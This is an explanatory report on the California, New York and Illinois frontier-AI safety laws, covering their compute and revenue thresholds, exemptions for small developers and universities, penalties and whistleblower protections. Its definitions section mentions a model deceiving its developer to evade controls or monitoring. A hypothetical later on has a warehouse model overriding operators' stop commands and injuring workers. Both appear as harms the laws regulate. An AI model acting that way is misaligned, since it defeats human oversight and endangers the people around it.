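# Exemptions for Small Firms and Universities in State AI Safety Laws, and Their Effect on Deterrence

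## State frontier-AI laws and the developers they spare

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier-AI law, which sets safety duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. All three laws place their main duties and fines on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and smaller developers have much lighter duties. New York also exempts colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. An exemption, or carve-out, removes a class of people or organizations from a statute's duties or penalties, either by name or by size.

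### What the laws regulate

All three statutes define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A foundation model has broad training data, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks, so the laws do not cover a system built for one narrow task, however much computing went into it. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This report calls the rest small frontier developers, a term the statutes do not use.

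In the findings that open SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), California's legislators wrote that without careful development, advanced AI systems could acquire capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but the legislators judged that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislature adopted much the same findings. Governors also cited federal inaction. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said before he signed his state's bill, as the Daily Herald reported.

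The same California findings explain why small firms get lighter treatment. The legislature wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further legislation, so it treated the exemption as provisional.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrower meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things in that incident:

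- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both the scale and the conduct. Bad medical advice from a model does not meet it if hundreds of patients are injured one at a time, and neither does an autonomous theft of $200 million. The statutes also exclude information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. California and New York do not count a fall in share value as property damage.

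The statutes list four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and the third is any harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can occur before anyone is harmed, so the theft of a model's weights is not by itself a critical safety incident if no one is hurt.

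### From SB 1047 to three statutes

The first attempt at a state frontier-AI law was California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to switch off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to using a model's cost and computation to decide whether the bill covered it, because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous".

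Wiener followed his earlier bill with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records that Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and that it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act mainly requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework that sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Wiener dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, pre-training duties, annual audits, and fines that rose with the cost of a model's computing. He kept a compute threshold, although Newsom had criticised the earlier one.

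New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December with an agreement that the legislature would amend it. In an accompanying memorandum, she criticized the act's broad obligations as lacking "adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

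Before the amendment, the 2025 text identified large developers by their spending on computing and forbade them to deploy a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended text, set out in full in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's revenue test instead and drops the ban. The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their former level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

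Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It copies most of California's text and adds a yearly independent audit of each large frontier developer, which neither of the other two laws requires. Large developers must have a disclosure statement on file from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit become compulsory on 1 January 2028.

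Summaries of these laws may describe an outdated version of New York's act. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (July 2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues wrote that New York counts only models with more than $100 million in compute costs and sets its catastrophe threshold at 100 people. Both points were true of the 2025 version, but the amended act has no cost test and sets the threshold at 50 people, as the other two states do.

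### Legal status in December 2026

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three acts in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later. On 22 October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) named these three states as the ones with frontier laws. Utah's HB 286 used the same compute threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. In September 2026 California added two laws that create a framework for independent AI audits and a registry of auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring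 independent audits, assessments* mentions no change to which developers SB 53 covers. No federal statute overrides any of these acts. Keith (2026) wrote on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that states were moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation.

That could change, because a valid federal law pre-empts, or displaces, state law that conflicts with it. SB 53 itself does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. In 2025, a federal budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, contained a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) interprets the vote as a clear rejection of such a moratorium.

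The Trump administration then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge the laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. A White House framework followed in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already displaces some state AI statutes by implication. As Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out, none of these is a statute. They can lead to lawsuits and withhold money, but a state law remains law until the state's legislature changes it, a court strikes it down or Congress displaces it. The courts have said little so far. Colorado replaced its broader AI act in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on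 the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against it.

The bill most likely to matter is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it in committee, with no further action. An earlier House draft by the same two members proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. The July bill is narrower. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. As Broadband Breakfast describes Section 9(b), the bill would bar states from adding requirements that AI developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Disclosure and incident reporting are the core of all three state acts, and Illinois added outside audits. Obernolte said he wanted a single national standard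 in place of a patchwork of state rules.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline more favourable to the states, under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Her outline came without full text, so it is not yet clear whether a state rule covering smaller developers would count as more protective. The July bill also preserves generally applicable law, which should include ordinary negligence law, so it would probably leave an injured person's right to sue unchanged.

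### Three ways to spare a developer

A legislature can exempt a developer based on its models, based on the company itself, or by naming the institution. The compute threshold applies to models. A laboratory whose models stay below 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer and has no obligations under these acts, even if it earns billions.

The revenue test applies to the company instead. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold is still a frontier developer, so it must publish a short report when it releases the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It does not have to write a frontier AI framework, and the state cannot fine it for breaking its remaining duties. New York's act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, whatever the size of the model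 or the university's budget.

### Fines, lawsuits and the reasons to take care

People who say that these laws exempt small developers from "liability" usually confuse civil penalties with lawsuits for harm. A civil penalty is a fine that the state recovers in court for a violation of the statute. Under all three acts, only the attorney general can sue for one over the main duties, and can do so even if nobody was harmed, for example when a developer fails to publish a required document. A lawsuit for harm is brought by the injured person, who usually has to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. The money goes to the victim and increases with the damage. Recklessness, which means knowingly disregarding a serious risk, can lead to harsher consequences for the defendant.

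The exemptions free developers from the acts' requirements but not from liability under existing law. New York's act creates no private right of action, so private parties cannot sue a developer merely for violating it, but it preserves all rights and remedies under existing law. California's SB 53 has a similar clause. Someone injured by a small developer's model in California can still bring the same negligence claim as before the act.

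Both kinds of legal threat are meant to work by deterrence. The prospect of paying later gives a developer a reason to be careful now. Economists measure the threat as an expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a developer would owe $1 million for a breach and puts the chance of having to pay at one in ten, the expected penalty is $100,000. A developer that thought only about money would buy a $60,000 safety test that removed that chance. It would not buy the test at $150,000, and the threat would have failed. Firms also care about their reputations and the people they might hurt, so this calculation understates their reasons to be careful. Damages can be far larger than a fine, but a company with $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether it causes $30 million of harm or $3 billion. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

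The legislators of California and New York wrote that safety would depend in part on frontier developers taking due care, in proportion to the foreseeable risks. They applied that expectation to all frontier developers but limited the fines to large ones. This raises the questions of whether exempt developers, who face lawsuits but no fines, have enough reason to take care, and whether lawsuits and fines together are enough to deter negligence by large developers. Critics of the laws often treat these as one problem, although a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Raising New York's fines tenfold would not affect a developer that the revenue test exempts, and lowering the revenue test to $50 million would only subject more firms to fines that may be too small to deter any of them.

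## How compute and revenue tests decide who is covered

The revenue test matters only for a company above the compute threshold. Both tests simply compare a total with a threshold, but the acts leave some doubt about which computing operations and whose revenue to count.

### Counting the operations

An operation is a single step of arithmetic. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26, and 10,000 such chips running continuously would need about 116 days. Every operation counts equally, even though a high-precision multiplication takes a chip far more work than a low-precision one.

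SB 53 counts the compute used in the "original training run" and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The other two acts do the same. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on narrower data, and reinforcement learning is training by reward. Because this later training counts, a model can cross the compute threshold after its release. If a laboratory uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run, releases the model, and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning for an update, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The updated model is a frontier model, although the original release was not.

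The acts do not mention compute used for abandoned trial runs or for generating training data with another model, and the most natural reading of "original training run" excludes both. A laboratory just under the threshold therefore has some discretion over what it counts, and outsiders can usually only estimate the total.

A developer can be covered before it finishes a training run. California's definition includes anyone who has begun to train a model and intends to use enough computing power on it. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same words. A company that starts a run planned at 3 × 10^26 is therefore a frontier developer even if it gives up halfway. Illinois's definition doesn't mention intention. It is also in the present tense, covering a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier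 model, while the other two states write "has trained". A company that trained one such model and then left the business would still be a frontier developer in California and New York, but in Illinois it could argue that it no longer is one.

### Who trained the model

New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. A federal agency that trained a frontier model would fall outside both acts, whatever its revenue. The same wording may exclude public universities.

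The acts do not explain what it means to "initiate" training. Usually one company plans the run, pays for it and keeps the model, so it is clear who initiated the training. It is less clear when a bank pays a start-up to train a model for it. The start-up does the training, but the bank arguably initiated it and has the higher revenue. If only the start-up counts, a large buyer can get its own frontier model from a supplier with light duties. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, lists this kind of outsourcing among the usual side effects of size thresholds.

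### Whether a fine-tuner must count the original run

Suppose a retailer with $2 billion in sales licenses a model whose developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train it. The retailer uses another 10^21 to teach it to answer questions about stock and returns. If the retailer counts only its own computing, it reaches a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. If it must also count the original training run, it has a frontier model and is a large frontier developer, so it must write a frontier AI framework.

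Whether fine-tuners have duties under SB 53 was disputed while the bill was still before the legislature. The Out of Control post argued that they have none, because the bill defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing. When a retailer fine-tunes an existing model, the retailer is the person, but somebody else used the computing for the original run. A reader replied by quoting the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original run as well as any fine-tuning applied to "a preceding foundation model", and asked why the count would not include the run that came before the fine-tuning.

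The retailer's modified model is probably a frontier model, but that does not make the retailer a frontier developer, because the developer definition separately depends on who used the computing power. The best argument for covering the retailer is that this condition refers to the "technical specifications" in the model definition, and so might adopt that definition's rule for counting compute as well as its threshold. But that reading would make the words "the person has used" almost redundant, and courts generally avoid such readings.

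The consequences also favour the narrow reading. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, according to a NAICS Association count cited in the post. On the broad reading, any of them that fine-tuned a frontier model would have the duties that legislators wrote for the leading laboratories, which is hard to reconcile with a law whose findings are about the most advanced systems.

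Illinois's law is less clear because it omits "the person has used" and refers only to training a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". One can still read this as the trainer's own computing, but the argument for also counting other people's computing is stronger than in California. Law firms have not resolved the question. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the act is not aimed at the AI tools that most businesses build or customise in-house, but this describes the act's purpose rather than its text. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* both restate the counting rule without addressing whose computing counts.

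The newsletter's writer also worried that the original developer might owe a new transparency report whenever someone else modifies its model. SB 53 requires a report from a frontier developer when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but a company does not deploy a version that someone else made and released. The writer's proposed clarification would do no harm, but the text already suggests that the original developer owes no report in this case.

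### Revenue, affiliates and the calendar year

Revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold even if it does not come from AI, and none of the definitions limits it to sales in the state or in the United States.

An affiliate is a person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a group from avoiding the revenue test by putting its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. Investors who lack control are not affiliates, so a technology company that puts $4 billion into a laboratory for a non-controlling minority stake does not add its revenue to the laboratory's. The acts do not define control, so it is unclear whether a shareholder with 40 percent of the votes and several board seats would be an affiliate. Acquisitions are also a hard case. If a conglomerate buys a tiny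 frontier developer in March 2027, the two become affiliates that day, and on the most natural reading the conglomerate's 2026 revenue counts at once, though the buyer could argue that the two were not affiliates in 2026.

Money from investors is not revenue in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether interest on that money counts, because the acts do not define "gross revenues." A start-up that holds $5 billion at 4 percent interest earns $200 million a year without selling anything. That is below the revenue threshold, but a start-up with more money might exceed it.

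The preceding-year rule sets a developer's status each January for the whole year. A laboratory that takes in $450 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 is small throughout 2027 and becomes large on 1 January 2028. AI companies' revenue announcements are a poor guide to this status because they usually give a run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If monthly revenue climbs in even steps from $10 million in January to $65 million in December, the year-end run rate is $780 million, but revenue for the year is $450 million, so the company is still small for the whole of the next year.

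In Illinois, the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. For a company that becomes large on 1 January 2029, it begins on 1 April. The framework clauses of the three acts have no such grace period.

### How the lines moved

California's lawmakers went through three versions of the test in 2025. In the bill as it stood on 8 July, a "large developer" was anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. In the first change, Senator Wiener agreed to add an annual revenue threshold of $100 million so that the bill would not place undue burdens on smaller start-ups, according to the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). The committee took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic,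 the developer of the Claude models, had published nine days before the hearing.

The case for a second test came partly from the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Its members concluded that a compute threshold, if used at all, works best as an easy initial filter for finding companies that may deserve closer scrutiny. They did not think any single measure could define the scope of a law.

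By 5 September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among changes meant to address opponents' concerns but gives no calculation for the new figure. The same amendments created the two tiers. A start-up with a frontier model and $80 million in revenue, which would have been outside the act under the July amendments, has light duties under the final text. Developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million avoid the full duties that the July version would have given them.

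New York first used a cost test. Its 2025 text, as published by the New York State Senate, covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing cost more than $100 million. SB 1047 had combined the same two figures. A start-up that spent $150 million on training and had no customers would have met the cost test, but it counts as small under the revenue test. Unlike a revenue test, a cost test also weakens as computing gets cheaper, because the price of 10^26 operations eventually falls below $100 million and models drop out of the law with no change in their capabilities.

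The 2025 text also had a clause on distillation, which means training a model on the output of another, usually larger, model. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. Readers were already using different versions that year. In the comments under *RTFB the RAISE Act*, one person quoted the clause with the $5 million floor, and another could not find the floor in the bill on the state senate's website. The rewritten act has neither the cost test nor the distillation clause. Outdated summaries are most misleading on this point, because a company that distils someone else's model would wrongly conclude from them that the act covers that model.

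Few officials can now change who is covered. SB 1047 would have created a board to update its scope, and the July version of SB 53 let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. Under the final act, changing the definitions would take a new statute. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them so that they still cover frontier models and "well-resourced" developers. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that it will qualify, and whether outsiders can verify this. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the state's act and will recommend updates from 2028. Illinois's emergency management agency will begin recommending updates by 2029.

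### Six developers

The table applies the tests to six cases. Except for Google DeepMind, the companies are invented.

| Developer | Compute and training | Revenue in the preceding year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up that has raised $3 billion, has almost no sales, and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Above the threshold | Below $500 million, because investment is not revenue | Small frontier developer |
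| Retailer with $2 billion in sales that fine-tunes a licensed frontier model | Far below on its own computing, above if the original run counts | Above $500 million | Probably outside the acts; large on the broad reading |
| Google DeepMind, a subsidiary of Alphabet | Above, for any model it trains with more than 10^26 operations | Alphabet's revenue counts | Large frontier developer |
| Firm that distils another company's model, using 10^25 operations of its own | Below, because the other company's run does not count | Irrelevant | Outside the acts |
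| Laboratory with a frontier model that takes in $450 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 | Above | 2026 revenue governs 2027 | Small in 2027, large from 1 January 2028 |
| Foreign developer that publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and belongs to a group with $10 billion in revenue | Above | Revenue abroad counts | Large frontier developer |

If the distilling firm trains a new model from scratch on the other model's answers, it has not modified anybody's model, and only its own computing operations count. If it downloads an existing model and trains that further on the answers, it is also a fine-tuner and faces the same uncertainty as the retailer. Under New York's 2025 text, its model could have been a frontier model in either case, but whether the main duties applied to the firm would still have depended on its total spending on computing.

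These laws may cover foreign developers. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Neither California nor Illinois limits its definition of a frontier developer by location, and New York's act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. However, states may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

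The committee's September analysis names R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of a modern frontier model, but that label does not determine whether the acts cover DeepSeek. They would cover it only if it had used more than 10^26 operations, and the main duties would apply only if its group also had more than $500 million in revenue.

### Leading laboratories in 2024 and 2025

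None of the acts was in force before 2026, so no laboratory was covered or exempt under them before that year. If the tests had applied earlier, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft would have exceeded the revenue threshold many times over, and OpenAI almost certainly would have exceeded it by 2025.

The AI company xAI illustrates the affiliate rule. The research group Epoch AI estimated in June 2025 that training xAI's Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold. xAI was founded in 2023, and its own 2024 sales may not have reached $500 million. But Elon Musk controlled both xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, which has billions of dollars in annual revenue. Companies under common control are affiliates, so xAI would have counted as large.

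Anthropic is the most likely exception. It had no controlling parent, and it began selling its models in 2023. For 2024, the revenue test would have used its 2023 revenue, which was very probably below the threshold. It would then have been a small frontier developer if it had begun a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations, and outside the acts otherwise. For 2025, the test would have used its revenue in calendar 2024, when sales were growing so fast that a run rate would be a misleading guide to the year's total. It may well have been small in 2025 too, and so subject only to the light duties.

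### How many companies the laws cover

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, a commentary written after the December 2025 executive order, gives the most specific published estimate of how many companies the law covers. It puts the number at about five to eight and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current foundation model passes the threshold of 10^26 operations, and that this threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs.

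These two claims are hard to reconcile. Revenue alone does not make a company a large frontier developer. If no model had passed the compute threshold, the act could cover only companies that were in the middle of a training run meant to pass it, or had abandoned one. The Brookings piece seems to treat revenue as a separate test, since it describes the act as applying to frontier models and "also" to companies with revenue over $500 million. On that reading, the act would cover thousands of banks, hospital systems and retailers.

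The claim that no model passes the threshold is almost certainly wrong. Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3 is an outside estimate, but it is more than four times the threshold, so it could be much too high and still contradict the claim. The committee's staff also disagreed with the claim. In the July analysis, they proposed a finding that 10^26 operations "captures the current frontier of foundation model development". The legislature left that finding out of the act, but it shows that the staff did not think the threshold was above every existing model. If current runs were several orders of magnitude smaller, they would also fall well below the 10^25 operations at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

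The rough estimate of five to eight large developers is more plausible, if only because so few organisations can afford such runs. All five named companies have enough revenue, and xAI is a sixth candidate. *Big tech, meet big oversight* (McDonald Hopkins, 2026) likewise names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies that Illinois's act is likely to affect. Foreign companies could push the number above eight, because on Crowell & Moring's reading the laws cover any that make a large enough model available in the three states.

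Forecasts suggest that the compute threshold will exclude fewer developers each year. The committee's September analysis cites a projection from the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute in 2026 as in 2023, and about 10,000 times as much by 2030. At that pace, a developer whose models used 10^24 operations in 2023 would reach the 10^26 threshold in 2026, and one whose models used only 10^22 would reach it in 2030. Few developers will keep up that pace, but the threshold stays fixed while chips improve, so the number of frontier developers should rise. Many of the newcomers would be small, and the revenue test would then decide coverage for more developers.

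New York will produce the first official count of large frontier developers. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and the new office must publish a list of those that have filed. Small frontier developers do not file, so their number will remain an estimate.

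## What a small developer still owes, and the fines it does not face

Small frontier developers have light duties under all three acts but face no fine for breaking them, because each act's main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

### The two sets of duties

The table lists the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and in the New York and Illinois acts. A large developer owes every duty in both columns.

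| Occasion | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report with seven basic facts | Add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incident | Report to the state within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois), and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Nothing further |
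| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk | Make none about following its own framework |
| Safety planning | None | Write, publish, follow and review each year a frontier AI framework |
| Using its own models internally | None | Send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months |
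| Registration | None | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs (New York, Illinois) |
| Audit | None | Hire an independent auditor every year (Illinois) |
| Staff who raise concerns | No retaliation, no gagging contracts, and a notice of rights (California, Illinois) | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel (California, Illinois) |

The seven facts in the short report are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. New York's codified text, in the State Senate's *Transparency requirements*, has the same list. None of the seven facts concerns danger. A start-up could release a model that gives expert help with biological weapons without ever having tested for that, and still publish a complete report.

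The ban on false statements does little to change this. A small developer complies if it never mentions catastrophic risk. It also complies if it wrongly calls its model safe, as long as it spoke in good faith and the claim was reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer must document much more. Its framework must cover ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles a model that gets around oversight inside the company. The acts let the developer decide what those policies say. In New York and Illinois, a privately held developer's disclosure statement must also name anyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. The auditor that Illinois requires can have no financial interest in the developer and must see the unredacted documents.

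SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk. Only its ban on false statements about following a framework is limited to large developers. Some summaries describe these two tiers wrongly. The Institute for Law & AI's otherwise careful *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* limits the first ban to large developers too.

### Whom the penalty clauses reach

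The penalty clause in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies only to a "large frontier developer". It covers four violations: failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a banned false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. Small developers share the duties behind the first three, but the clause does not penalize them for breaking those duties.

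A court could fine a small developer under this clause only by ignoring the word "large". That is very unlikely, because the legislature defined "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" separately and used one and then the other in consecutive paragraphs of the ban on false statements.

Under section 1427 of New York's rewritten act, as printed in the January 2026 bill, the attorney general may seek a penalty "where a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", and the other violations it lists follow California's. Section 25(a) of the Illinois act also begins with "A large frontier developer" and adds a missed audit to the violations. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while the other two states allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

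New York and Illinois each have a second, smaller penalty with looser wording. The state agency can fine "any person" $1,000 a day for developing, deploying or operating a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement. Small developers probably don't face this fine either, because it is for lacking a statement "as required by this section", and that section requires one only from large frontier developers. But neither act defines a large frontier model, and the phrase taken alone might cover a start-up with a very big model.

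Few companies may be in this position so far. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That left xAI as the only known company with duties but no exposure to the main fines. But under the affiliate rule, SpaceX's revenue would have made xAI large. If so, no publicly known company was in this position at that time, though any start-up that later crossed the compute threshold would be.

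### A concealed incident

Suppose a start-up with $80 million in revenue has a frontier model running in warehouses in all three states. On 1 March 2027, the model is directing robots in an Illinois warehouse when it overrides its operator's commands to stop, and three workers are hurt. The start-up's engineers find the cause that day. All three acts treat a loss of control that causes bodily injury as a critical safety incident, so the company must report it to New York and Illinois by 4 March and to California by 16 March. Its managers file nothing and tell customers that a sensor failed.

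If the company were large, each state's attorney general could sue it for a civil penalty, but none can use the penalty clause against the start-up. The clauses do not mention injunctions either, so the acts give the attorneys general no express power to make the start-up file its report. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, but the clause granting this power does not mention penalties. Even the story about the sensor may not violate the ban on false statements. That ban concerns catastrophic risk, and an accident that injures three people falls far short of the definition of such risk, although a lawyer could argue that hiding a loss of control misrepresents how the company manages it.

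The states can still learn of the incident from the warehouse's owner or an injured worker, because all three acts let members of the public report incidents. Officials may review these reports and pass them to other agencies, but they are not required to review them. Outsiders cannot check whether the start-up filed its own report, because all three states exempt developers' incident reports from their public-records laws. The injured workers can sue for negligence whatever the state does, if they find out that the model was at fault.

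### What employees can do

An employee may be the person most likely to expose the concealment. California's whistleblower rules apply to every frontier developer, including small ones. The company may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company has violated the act. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Missing the reporting deadline violates the act even when there is no fine, so these rules would protect a safety engineer who told the attorney general about the warehouse.

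If the start-up dismissed her, she could sue it herself. She would have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, a much higher standard than hers. The court could order temporary relief that stays in force during an appeal and make the company pay her lawyers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, which compared the three acts in July 2026, identifies these retaliation suits as the private claims that SB 53 authorises.

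Her lawsuit would be about the dismissal, though, so she would have nothing to sue over if the managers left her alone. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's Labor Commissioner can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for violating whistleblower protections. A small developer can face that fine for how it treats its staff, but it would face no fine for the missing report.

The protection has other limits:

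- It covers employees but not contractors. The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts of the bill had included contractors and board members, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.
- It applies only to people employed under California law, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. The engineers of a Texas start-up would not have it, even if Californians used the model.
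- The start-up does not have to set up an anonymous internal channel, report back each month to the person who complained, or tell its directors about complaints every quarter.

Employees outside safety roles must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects any employee who reports a violation of law. Both this statute and SB 53 protect fewer reports at a small developer, because it has fewer duties to violate. Skipping a test that the framework promises is a reportable violation at a large developer, but a small developer needs no framework, so skipping the same test may not be a violation. A covered employee could then claim SB 53's protection only if she reasonably believed that the danger met the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

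Under SB 53, covered employees can report a catastrophic danger before it materialises, and any employee can report a missing transparency report. The Public Press therefore overstated the problem when it compared SB 53 with other safety laws and marked it as giving no protection before harm occurs. Its criticism is fairer for dangers below the catastrophic threshold.

In Illinois, a small developer also may not retaliate against covered employees. The legislature also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. An employee who wanted to sue would probably have to use the general act, because the AI law creates no private right of action and lacks California's rules on lawyers' fees and injunctions. New York's frontier act has no whistleblower section, so the state relies on existing law, which the Public Press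 describes as protecting employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That law does not require a danger to more than 50 people, so an engineer in New York may be better protected than one in California when the danger is serious but not catastrophic.

### Whether other laws fill the gap

Illinois's act, like the other two, preserves duties and remedies under existing law. These clauses, including New York's in the New York State Senate's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, stop a small developer from arguing that the frontier act replaced the laws that already applied to it, but they create no new penalty.

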